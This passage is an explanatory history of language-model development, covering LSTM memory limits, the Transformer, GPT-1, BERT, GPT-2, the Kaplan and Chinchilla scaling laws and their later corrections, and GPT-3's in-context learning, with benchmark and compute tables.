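The benchmark that showed such steady progress was poorly suited to exposing the LSTM's weaknesses. Its sentences are in random order, so remembering the previous sentence doesn't help a model, and Chelba and colleagues warned that the benchmark was no use for testing long context. In training, Jozefowicz and colleagues sent errors back through only 20 words at a time, about the length of a sentence. In *No News is Good News* (2021), Ngo, Araújo and colleagues added that the benchmark's news goes out of date and that it rewards imitating newspaper style without regard to facts.

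In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018), Khandelwal, He and colleagues measured how far back an LSTM's memory went in continuous text. They trained one standard model on newspaper articles and another on Wikipedia, then altered the preceding text at test time. Perplexity was within 1% of its best value when the models saw only the last 150 or so tokens of newspaper text, or about 250 of Wikipedia. Shuffling the words more than 50 tokens back made no difference, but replacing them with random words did. At that distance the LSTM kept a rough idea of the topic but lost the word order. It would have made much the same use of a distant "Scientist killed by raging virus" as of "Virus killed by raging scientist", examples from *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015).

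Khandelwal and colleagues also varied the number of layers and the size of the hidden state. This changed the perplexity but not how it depended on context length. Within the range they tried, larger models therefore predicted better without having a longer memory. Their training sets had only 0.9 and 2.1 million tokens, and an LSTM trained on a thousand times as much text might use more of the context. The measured damage from scrambling is an upper limit, since the models never saw scrambled text in training.

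### The switch to the Transformer

The study came out a year after the Transformer, so it cannot have prompted the move away from recurrence. The motive in 2017 was mostly speed. Recurrent networks process each text word by word, so long texts took longest. Researchers could process many texts at once, but as Vaswani and colleagues pointed out, fewer long texts fit into a GPU's memory together. Other groups had already replaced recurrence with convolution, which combines information from neighbouring positions but needs several layers to connect distant words. Vaswani and colleagues kept the attention that had improved the translation models and removed the recurrent networks around it.

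They tested it on the standard translation tasks against the best published systems, among them Google's own recurrent translator, GNMT, and the convolutional ConvS2S. An ensemble averages several trained networks. Training compute is in units of 10¹⁸ operations:

| System | BLEU, English–German | BLEU, English–French | Compute, German | Compute, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 39.9 | 23 | 140 |
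| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 | 150 |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.3 | 41.2 | 180 | 1,100 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 | 77 | 1,200 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 | 23 |

The compute figures are estimates, calculated by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and their typical speed. Both Transformer models trained on one machine with eight GPUs, the base model for 12 hours and the big one for three and a half days. On translation into German, even the base model beat every earlier system, with about a third of the compute of the one that had used the least. The big model used as much compute as a single GNMT model and scored 3.8 BLEU points higher.

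The French results are less clear-cut. The base model did worse than the older systems, and only the big model, with 213 million parameters instead of 65 million and three times as many training steps, took the lead. The paper reports the big model's score inconsistently. The abstract and results table give 41.8, but one sentence gives 41.0, which would put it slightly behind both ensembles. Either way, it used about a sixth of the compute of a single GNMT. The French task had eight times as many sentence pairs as the German one, so there was more for a larger model to learn. The new design made each operation more useful, and the team used part of the compute it saved to train a larger model.

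Shazeer, one of the Transformer's designers, had also worked on the giant LSTMs of 2016, so enlarging a flawed design had not stopped him from looking for a better one. The designers discussed two flaws in the Transformer: its computation grew with the square of the sequence length, and its weighted averages blurred the states they combined. To counter the blurring, they ran eight smaller attention operations in parallel, which scored 25.8 BLEU on their development data, against 24.9 for a single operation.

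Researchers could train a Transformer on one machine in about 12 hours and compare it with existing systems on the same sentences. But those sentences were short, and the paper covered only translation and the grammatical analysis of sentences. It was unclear whether the Transformer was also better at predicting running text, and whether its lead would hold as models grew, until researchers at OpenAI compared it with LSTMs at many sizes in 2020.

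## GPT-1 and GPT-2: a plain one-directional design, 2018 to 2019

A year before its first GPT model, OpenAI was still using recurrent networks. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a single-layer LSTM variant with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network read one byte (roughly one character) at a time and was trained only to predict the next one. Training took a month on four GPUs.

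The researchers then tested whether the network had learned anything beyond spelling and phrasing. They ran sentences from film reviews through it, took the 4,096 numbers in its memory at the end of each, and trained a linear classifier on them to label the sentence positive or negative. The classifier was right 91.8% of the time, against 90.2% for the previous record, which combined 30 models. It needed 232 labelled examples to match that record, according to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), while the older systems had used 6,920.

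Nearly all of this information was in one unit. With that unit alone, the team classified 92.3% of a set of longer film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% using all 4,096 units. When they fixed the unit at a positive or negative value and generated text, the network mostly produced reviews of that kind. They had trained the network without sentiment labels. Radford and colleagues suggested that it may have learned sentiment because pleased and angry customers use different words, so tracking a customer's mood helps to predict the next character, but they left the question open.

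The method was weaker on other material, such as reviews of restaurants and other businesses. There, 10,000 times as many labelled examples raised accuracy by little more than one percentage point, and the result was slightly worse than that of a linear classifier that counted word sequences. The researchers blamed the narrow training text and the network's poor memory for long documents, and proposed a larger model, a better architecture and a wider mix of text. OpenAI already believed that the effect was general to certain large networks that predict the next step in their input, although its evidence came from one network trained on one kind of text.

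### GPT-1

In June 2018 OpenAI changed both the architecture and the training text. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, describes a Transformer with 12 layers, about 117 million parameters and a context window of 512 tokens. It was trained on more than 7,000 unpublished books in genres including adventure, fantasy and romance. The One Billion Word Benchmark was about the same size, but its sentences were shuffled.

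GPT-1 needed a second stage of training, called fine-tuning, before it could do a particular task. The team added one small layer of weights that turned the model's final vector into probabilities for the possible answers, then trained the whole network on labelled examples, usually for three passes. They rewrote each task as a row of tokens, whereas earlier methods had often required a new network design for each task. To test whether one sentence follows from another, for instance, they joined the two sentences with a separator. For multiple-choice questions, they ran the model once for each answer and compared the scores.

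GPT-1 set new records on 9 of 12 tasks. On questions from school English exams it scored 59.0%, against 53.3% for the best earlier system, a combination of nine models. It did worse than an earlier system on one inference test with only about 2,500 training examples. On eight of the tasks, the team measured what pretraining and the Transformer each contributed. The average score was 74.7 for the full method, 69.1 with an LSTM in place of the Transformer, and 59.9 for a Transformer without pretraining. The LSTM had only one layer, which makes the comparison between architectures weak, but the benefit of pretraining is clear.

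OpenAI argued in its announcement that learning from unlabelled text scales well as compute and raw data grow. It also reported that GPT-1 took 30 days to train on one machine with eight GPUs, according to *LLMs之GPT*, a Chinese translation. That is about 83 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than the estimated 140 × 10¹⁸ for Google's recurrent translator on French. OpenAI concluded that more compute and data could bring much improvement.

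### BERT and the cost of reading in one direction

Four months later, a team at Google beat GPT-1 with a model of the same size. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) called the left-to-right design the "major limitation" of GPT-1 and similar models. If the second word of the sentence about the plumber's boots is hidden, as in "The ___ that the plumber left beside the boiler are muddy", a left-to-right model can use only "The" to predict it. A model that uses both sides also has "are muddy", which suggests something plural that can get dirty.

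Next-word prediction works only if the later words are hidden, so BERT, which uses the text on both sides of a word, needed a different training objective. Devlin and colleagues chose 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to recover the originals from the surrounding text. They also trained it to predict whether one passage followed another in the source.

On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, GPT-1 had scored 72.8. BERT's larger version, with 340 million parameters, scored 80.5. Leaving out one faulty test, GPT-1 averaged 75.1, the BERT of equal size 79.6 and the larger one 82.1. BERT had also trained on about four times as much text, so Devlin and colleagues ran a fairer test. They trained two models of equal size on the same data, one on hidden words and the other from left to right, and left out the passage-order task for both:

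| Task | Both directions | Left to right |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a sentence is positive or negative | 92.6 | 92.1 |
| Decide whether a sentence answers a question | 84.9 | 84.3 |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | 83.9 | 82.1 |
| Decide whether two sentences mean the same | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| Mark the answer to a question in a passage | 87.9 | 77.8 |

The handicap was smallest on tasks where a model can read everything before giving one answer. Marking an answer in a passage is harder for a left-to-right model because it must make a decision about each word without seeing the words that follow. To compensate, the team added a small recurrent network that read in both directions, which raised the last score to 84.9, still three points behind.

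The same paper gave evidence for building larger models. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT at six sizes, and accuracy on the follows-or-contradicts task rose from 77.9% with 3 layers to 86.6% with 24. Larger models also did better on the same-meaning task, which had only 3,600 labelled examples.

### Why OpenAI kept the weaker-scoring design

GPT-1 came out before BERT, so OpenAI did not originally choose its design over BERT's. It did decide to keep that design for GPT-2, and *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives the reasons. A left-to-right model can write text, and its probabilities can be multiplied to score any complete text. BERT trains with most of the words on both sides in place, but a model writing from left to right has no words on the right yet.

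The other reason is that almost any language task can be written as a text to continue. A translation exercise, for example, is the instruction "translate to French", then an English passage, then its French version. A model that predicts the French version well from the text before it is translating. Ordinary supervised training would minimise the loss on the answer only, while pretraining minimises it on every token, including those of the answer, so a model with the lowest possible loss on all the tokens would also have the lowest possible loss on the answers.

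This holds only for a perfectly trained model. In early experiments, Radford and colleagues found that sufficiently large models did learn tasks in this way, but much more slowly than with direct supervision. They still preferred it to collecting labelled examples, because they expected a general system to need hundreds or thousands of task datasets, and the two most ambitious efforts until then had combined 10 and 17. Web pages already contain many unplanned demonstrations, such as an English article that quotes a French sentence and then translates it.

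Radford and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether more data and a larger model would overcome the inefficiency of one-directional designs shown by BERT. They planned to fine-tune GPT-2 on GLUE to find out. They did not claim that their design was better at understanding text.

### GPT-2

The largest GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-1. The architecture was almost the same, apart from some changes that made deep networks easier to train and a context window of 1,024 tokens. The main change was the data. Existing collections of web pages contained a lot of unintelligible text, so the team collected only pages behind Reddit links that had earned at least three points from users. They removed Wikipedia because many tests draw on it. The resulting dataset, WebText, contained about 8 million documents and 40 GB of text.

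The team trained four sizes of the model and tested each on the tasks zero-shot, meaning without any further training. The table includes two of these tests, perplexity on Wikipedia articles and LAMBADA. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, which people can do only with at least 50 tokens of context.

| Parameters (millions) | Layers | Vector length | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Accuracy, LAMBADA |
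|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 | 12 | 768 | 29.4 | 46.0% |
| 355 | 24 | 1,024 | 22.8 | 55.5% |
| 774 | 36 | 1,280 | 19.9 | 60.1% |
| 1,558 | 48 | 1,600 | 18.3 | 63.2% |
| Previous record | | | 39.1 | 59.2% |

The parameter counts are those OpenAI used in August 2019. The paper's slightly lower counts were wrong, according to a note in OpenAI's *gpt-2* code repository.

GPT-2 broke the record on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without training on any of them. On the eighth, the One Billion Word Benchmark, its perplexity was 42.2, while the record was 21.8. Even the best single LSTM of 2016 had done better there, though it had trained on that benchmark's text.

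GPT-2 did poorly on most practical tasks. Its best result was in answering questions about a passage, where it scored 55 out of 100, compared with 89 for people, and matched or beat three of four systems trained on 127,000 examples. Radford and colleagues noticed that GPT-2 often used shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the passage.

To get summaries from GPT-2, OpenAI's researchers added "TL;DR:" (internet slang for "too long; didn't read") to the end of news articles. GPT-2 scored 21.4 on the standard measure, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0, and the best system scored 32.8. GPT-2 also got details wrong, such as the number of cars in a crash. The added text did affect what the model produced, since its score fell to 15.0 without it.

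To test translation, the team showed GPT-2 a few pairs of translated sentences and then a new sentence to translate. It scored 5 BLEU from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word with a dictionary equivalent. From French into English it scored 11.5, compared with 33.5 for the best system trained without translated pairs. The team had tried to remove all non-English pages from WebText, leaving only about 10 MB of French, so much of the poor translation was due to the data. On factual questions GPT-2 was right 4.1% of the time, compared with 30% to 50% for systems that searched documents.

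OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed faults in the model's writing, including repetition, sudden changes of topic and descriptions of fires burning under water. Radford and colleagues wrote that its zero-shot performance was "far from use-able" in practice. The case for continuing to scale rested on comparing models of different sizes. The smallest answered fewer than 1% of the factual questions correctly, and the largest answered 5.3 times as many.

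### Broader data or a larger model

Amodei told Patel in 2023 that he had long thought next-word prediction could lead far, but that GPT-1 convinced him. One pretrained model needed only a little fine-tuning to handle many tasks, which he described as "halfway to everywhere". In a second interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he recalled that models trained on narrow collections, including GPT-1, did not generalise well to other kinds of text, and that this changed only with training on a broad sample of the web. He remembered giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, using a rough version of a statistical method that nobody had taught it.

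Such recollections are weaker evidence than documents from the time. Amodei, for example, dated GPT-1 to 2017, a year too early. The 2017 sentiment paper does support his point about data, since it called for a wider mix of text. But the smallest GPT-2, which was the same size as GPT-1 and trained on the broad data, was almost useless at factual questions, so size mattered as well as breadth.

### Why underfitting favoured a larger model

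Radford and colleagues reported that all four models "still underfit WebText". An underfit model has about the same high loss on its training text and on new text. It may be too small, or trained too briefly, to capture all the patterns in the text. An overfit model has memorised its training text, so its loss is low there and much higher on new text, and a larger model may only memorise more. Overfitting had limited the biggest one-layer LSTM of 2016 until Jozefowicz and colleagues added strong dropout.

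Equal losses on training text and unseen text do not prove underfitting. No model can predict text perfectly, and one that had learned everything predictable would also do equally well on both. But both losses fell together as the models grew, which means there was still something to learn. Loss on unseen text was also still falling when training stopped.

The team also checked for memorisation by searching WebText for eight-word sequences from the test sets. On average, 3.2% of the sequences appeared in WebText, compared with 5.9% in the test sets' own training sets. When the team removed every LAMBADA passage with any overlap, accuracy fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

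Underfitting was a good reason to expect a lower loss from a larger model of the same design, but not a reason to prefer that design, since an LSTM or a BERT can underfit too. It also left the size of the gain uncertain. Radford and colleagues described the improvement as log-linear, meaning that performance rises by roughly the same amount each time the model grows by the same factor. On LAMBADA, however, the gain per doubling shrank from about 6 percentage points between the two smallest models to about 3 between the two largest, though longer training might have narrowed that difference. OpenAI still expected performance on tasks such as translation and question answering to keep rising with more compute and data, because it regarded these tasks as part of predicting text in general. It presented this as a hypothesis and tested it the following year with GPT-3.

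## The scaling laws: predicting a large model from small ones

In 2019, OpenAI argued from four sizes of one model that a larger GPT-2 would do better. Baidu, where Amodei had watched speech recognition improve with scale, had already measured the effect much more systematically. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reported experiments on translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition that used about 50 years of GPU time.

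For each task, the team took samples of the training data that doubled in size, the largest 100 to 1,000 times as big as the smallest. At each size they searched for the model with the lowest error on unseen examples. The errors followed a power law:

error = α · m^β

Here m is the amount of training data, α is a constant and β is a negative number that sets how fast the error falls. In a power law, multiplying m by ten always multiplies the error by the same factor, so the points lie on a straight line when both axes are in powers of ten. For Deep Speech 2, the speech recogniser that Amodei had worked on, β was −0.30, so ten times as much speech halved the error. For LSTMs that predicted the next word, β was −0.066, so ten times as much text lowered the loss by only 14%.

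LSTMs with two and four layers, and a recurrent network with a quite different architecture, all improved at the same rate with more data. The four-layer LSTM did about 1.5% worse than the two-layer one regardless of how much data they had. Hestness and colleagues concluded that a better architecture reduces error but does not make it fall faster as data grows. They wrote that architectural advances often depend on "unreliable epiphany", and recommended larger datasets and more compute as a "lower-risk" complement. Their evidence about architecture was narrow, since all their language models were recurrent, and researchers have since fitted separate curves to rival designs.

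Reaching the power-law line also took tuning. When language models trained on the larger samples had errors above the line, the Baidu team treated this as a sign of bad training settings, searched for better ones and usually closed much of the gap. The power law therefore describes well-tuned models. Researchers who treat every departure from it as a fault to fix may be slow to notice a real change in the trend. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) called the Baidu results strikingly consistent, but objected that they came with no efficient way to choose the model that would reach the line.

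### OpenAI's three formulas

In January 2020 OpenAI published a larger study devoted to language, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, about the size of the largest GPT-2, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They fitted one formula for each of three quantities: the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the compute C. Each formula holds when the other two quantities are not limiting the model's performance.

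| Quantity | Loss | Effect of doubling it | Effect of ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | −5% | −16% |
| Training tokens | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | −6% | −20% |
| Compute | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | −3% | −11% |

Compute is measured here in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is about what it took to train GPT-1. The compute formula fitted runs that differed in size by a factor of about 100 million, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend changing in the largest runs. Loss on books and Wikipedia, which the models had not trained on, fell at nearly the same rate as loss on web text.

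The way the team divided the parameters between depth and width made little difference to the loss. A model with 6 layers and vectors of 4,288 numbers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 layers and vectors of 1,600. A company therefore did not have to find the ideal shape before paying for a large run. But because the exponent relating loss to compute is only 0.05, lowering the loss by 3% takes nearly twice the compute, so a design with a small advantage in loss can save a lot of money.

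Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the same text with the same 1,024-token context, and compared them with Transformers of equal parameter count. The LSTMs predicted tokens early in the context as well as the Transformers did, but they were worse on later tokens. This agrees with the 2018 finding that LSTMs retain word order for only about 50 tokens, since early tokens have little preceding text to retain. So the Transformer was also better on running text, which the 2017 translation tests had left open, because it retained more of the earlier text. A third design, a Transformer that uses the same weights repeatedly, did slightly better for its number of parameters but needed more compute per parameter.

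### A forecast for GPT-3 and beyond

Later in 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3 and seven smaller models, and fitted a new formula to them:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The natural logarithm of 3,640 is 8.20, and 8.20 × 0.048 is 0.394. Since e^(−0.394) is 0.675, the loss is 2.57 × 0.675, or about 1.73. The same steps give the loss, and from it the perplexity, for other budgets:

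| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Relative to GPT-3 | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 364 | one tenth | 1.94 | 6.9 |
| 3,640 | the same | 1.73 | 5.7 |
| 36,400 | 10 times | 1.55 | 4.7 |
| 364,000 | 100 times | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| 3,640,000 | 1,000 times | 1.24 | 3.5 |

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about a tenth, so halving the loss would take nearly two million times the compute. The returns diminish at a steady rate that a buyer of compute can calculate.

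The January 2020 formula can be checked against GPT-3, which came out later and was far larger than any model in the study. For GPT-3's training compute of 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the formula gives a loss of (3.1 × 10⁸ / 3,640)^0.05, or 1.76, against 1.73 from the later fit. Without its correction for how many tokens the models processed at each training step, the formula gives 1.61. The two studies also measured loss on different text, so the close match is partly luck. Even so, a formula fitted to small models predicted the loss of a much larger one to within about 10%.

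Scaling laws made the result of a large training run seem predictable. A company could train models with a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the planned compute, which would add about 11% to the total, then fit a line to their losses and extend it to predict the loss of the full-size model. During the main run, engineers could compare the loss with the forecast and look for a fault if the two diverged. The forecast was important because companies can usually afford to train a model of this size only once, as Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind wrote in 2022. Companies could not make such a forecast for an architecture that did not yet exist.

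### What a lower loss does not reveal

The formula gives the return in units of loss, which isn't useful in itself. Loss is an average over all tokens, and a useful ability may affect very few of them. Suppose a model cannot tell whether "is" or "are" should follow "The boots that the plumber left beside the boiler". If it gives each a probability of one half, its loss on that token is 0.69. If such a choice comes up once every hundred tokens, learning the grammar perfectly lowers the average loss by 0.007, less than half a percent of GPT-3's 1.73. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3 by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, makes the same point with "he" and "she". Branwen extrapolated the formula to a loss of 1.24 but knew of nobody who could tell which abilities a model with that loss would have.

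Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, quote the usual definition of an "emergent" ability: small models lack it, large ones have it, and extrapolating from the small ones could not have predicted it. They also cite work that attributes most of the sharp jumps to how researchers score the tests. When only a fully correct answer counts, steady progress can look like a leap. For example, a model's chance of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right might rise steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%. If the digits are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right is the fifth power of those figures, which rises from 3% to 33% to 77%.

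This explanation makes the jumps somewhat less mysterious, but planning is still a problem because users need the whole sum to be right and the scaling law forecasts neither score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international panel of experts, notes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. Larger models can also do worse on certain tasks, which the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes as "inverse scaling".

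The law also does not guarantee that the trend will continue. Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory of why it held, and wrote that this made it hard to know when to trust it. If the loss followed their formula forever, it would approach zero, which is impossible because text cannot be predicted perfectly. They also found a contradiction in their own results. They recommended increasing training data so slowly as compute grew that the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss their data formula allowed. This would happen at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, though these estimates could be off by a factor of ten. They suggested that a Transformer might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text.

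GPT-3 came within a factor of three of that amount of compute and stayed close to the line. The largest runs now exceed 10²⁶ operations, more than 100 times the collision point. There is still no complete theory of why the exponents have the values they do. Shu and colleagues derive power laws for model size and data from assumptions about a network's layers, but they regard this as only a partial answer.

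### Chinchilla and the split between size and data

The contradiction came from the advice on how to divide a budget. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, two to compute the prediction and four to send the error back, so:

C ≈ 6 · N · D

A fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues found that, for compute C, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and train it on about twice as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data", they wrote. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, and other developers trained models of up to 530 billion parameters on about the same amount of text.

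Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested this advice with more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each, giving the smaller models more text. For every budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models lacked capacity and larger ones were trained on too little text. As the compute budget C increased, the best model size grew as C^0.49 and the best amount of text as C^0.51. Two other analyses gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46 for model size. Size and data should therefore grow together, with about 20 tokens for each parameter.

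The rule turns a budget into a model. If D is 20N, then C is 120N², and N is the square root of C/120. DeepMind had recently trained a model called Gopher with 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, using 5.76 × 10²³ operations. The formula gives 69 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens for the same budget. Hoffmann and colleagues trained such a model, Chinchilla, and compared the two:

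| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE (high-school reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 28.2% | 35.5% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |

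Chinchilla also did better than the 530-billion-parameter model on most of the tests they shared, although by the six-operations rule the larger model had used almost 50% more compute. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, so it was much cheaper to run. The comparison with Gopher was imperfect because the team had also changed the training algorithm and the mix of text, and they had only two runs at this scale. By the same rule, GPT-3's compute would have been better used to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

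The size of the waste follows from the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed for the loss, which has a floor E for the part of language that nobody can predict:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, found that the published constants fit the reconstructed data poorly. Their corrected values are 1.817 for E, 482 and 0.348 for A and α, and 2,085 and 0.366 for B and β. With these values, Gopher's limited size adds 0.050 to the floor and its shortage of text adds 0.132. The corresponding figures for Chinchilla are 0.081 and 0.075, so its total predicted loss is lower. By this formula, a well-balanced model could have matched Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute.

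Chinchilla also shows that a small drop in loss can come with a large gain in abilities. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, its loss was only about 4% lower than Gopher's (a perplexity of 7.16 instead of 7.75), yet its MMLU score was 7.6 points higher. A year earlier, 73 experienced forecasters had predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%, a level Chinchilla passed in March 2022.

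### Why the first formula was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Developers usually lower it gradually towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model, so shorter runs stopped before it had come down. This was a reasonable guess, but it was mostly wrong. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the OpenAI result and then corrected its method one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs:

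| Cumulative change | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| The 2020 method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the final layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the training settings for each model size instead | 0.50 |

Kaplan and colleagues first got 0.88, then adjusted it to 0.73 to allow for some of their training settings. Most of the remaining error came from the smallest models. Kaplan and colleagues' count of operations left out the final layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Omitting it understates the work by about 10% in the larger models that Porian and colleagues trained, but by about 90% in the smallest. This made small models appear to need much less computation than they did, so the best model size appeared to rise more steeply with the compute budget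 than it does.

The warm-up added to the problem. Training started with tiny adjustments to the weights and increased them over the first 3,000 steps, or 1.6 billion tokens. For a small model, that was at least as long as the ideal run, so the model had to read more text than it needed just to get past the warm-up. Hoffmann and colleagues had expected that matching the learning-rate schedule to each run would matter, but it changed the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57.

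Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mainly by calculation. The 2020 study had left the tables of token vectors out of its parameter counts, though they make up most of a very small Transformer, as they did of Google's giant LSTMs. Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla formula, removed the tables from the count and kept to the model sizes of the 2020 study. This gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the original 0.73. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 with the tables counted and 0.74 without them. The 2024 experiments suggest that the error came from the parameter counting and the settings for small models, although *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still attributes it to extrapolating from the early part of training.

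The OpenAI paper's own formula for avoiding overfitting required data to grow as C^0.54, where C is training compute. That exponent is close to the one DeepMind later found and twice the one the paper recommended. Kaplan and colleagues noticed the conflict but took it as a possible sign of a limit on how well text can be predicted.

The mistake was expensive, but it hardly weakened the case for scaling, because loss fell as the compute budget grew under either way of dividing it between model size and training data. GPT-3 followed its predicted line despite a poor split because the smaller models on that line had also been trained on 300 billion tokens. The smooth line was therefore good evidence that more compute would help, but not that developers were using it well. DeepMind could find the error because the claim was exact enough to test with small models. The correction made scaling more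 attractive, since the same money now bought a better model.

### The laws in 2026 and the case of GPT-4.5

Researchers are still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines elements of the OpenAI and DeepMind versions, and fits and extrapolates better than Chinchilla's in most of its tests. However, it was only slightly more accurate for the furthest extrapolation from a full set of training runs. A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter still gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but developers now often exceed it on purpose. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter. Exceeding the ratio makes a small model more expensive to train, but the model is cheaper to use than a larger one.

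The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the laws as a guide to investment, but one that may break down and does not predict economic value. Its example is GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and discontinued even though it fitted the trend. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet did better on a range of tests, including graduate-level science questions. By then developers were getting more of their gains from training models to reason at length before answering, which the pretraining formulas do not cover.

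GPT-4.5 is evidence for the scaling law as far as loss is concerned, even though the product was withdrawn. It also shows that a company can get the improvement it paid for and still find a cheaper model more useful. Branwen's essay estimated that training GPT-3 cost about $5 million. By early 2026 the largest runs cost about $500 million in compute alone, and the safety report expected the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. The report called such spending a bet on uncertain returns.

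## GPT-3: scaling a design whose authors listed its flaws

OpenAI tested its scaling formula with GPT-3, which it presented in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2, and a context window of 2,048 tokens, twice as long as GPT-2's. Training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute and cost an estimated $5 million, a huge sum for a language model. But Gwern Branwen pointed out in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the compute was only about twice the estimate for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

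Brown and colleagues kept GPT-2's architecture almost unchanged, except that in every second layer each position could attend only to nearby tokens, which saves computation. About 60% of the training text came from a filtered copy of the web, and the rest from books, Wikipedia and pages linked on Reddit. A bug in the team's filter left parts of several test sets in the training text. Retraining would have cost too much, so the team scored GPT-3 again without the suspect questions, and on most tests its score barely changed.

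### Learning from examples in the prompt

GPT-1 and BERT needed fine-tuning on labelled examples for each new task. To avoid this, Brown and colleagues put a few solved examples into the prompt (the text the model continues), followed by an unsolved one. Given "boot: boots, mouse: mice, ox:", a good model continues with "oxen". Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's weights do not change, so nothing carries over to the next prompt. A few-shot prompt holds as many examples as fit, usually 10 to 100. A one-shot prompt holds one example, and a zero-shot prompt has only an instruction.

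The scaling law predicted GPT-3's loss, but not its ability to learn in context. GPT-2 had correctly answered only 4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search engine queries. Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that in-context learning would improve with size, as the loss did, and built GPT-3 to test this.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
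| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| Natural Questions | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% | 44.5% |

On both sets of questions, the best earlier system had been trained on the task and could search a store of documents, while GPT-3 answered from its weights alone.

On LAMBADA, whether examples helped depended on the model's size. Nothing in a passage indicates that it must end with exactly one more word, but examples can make this clear. They raised GPT-3's accuracy by 10 percentage points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20.

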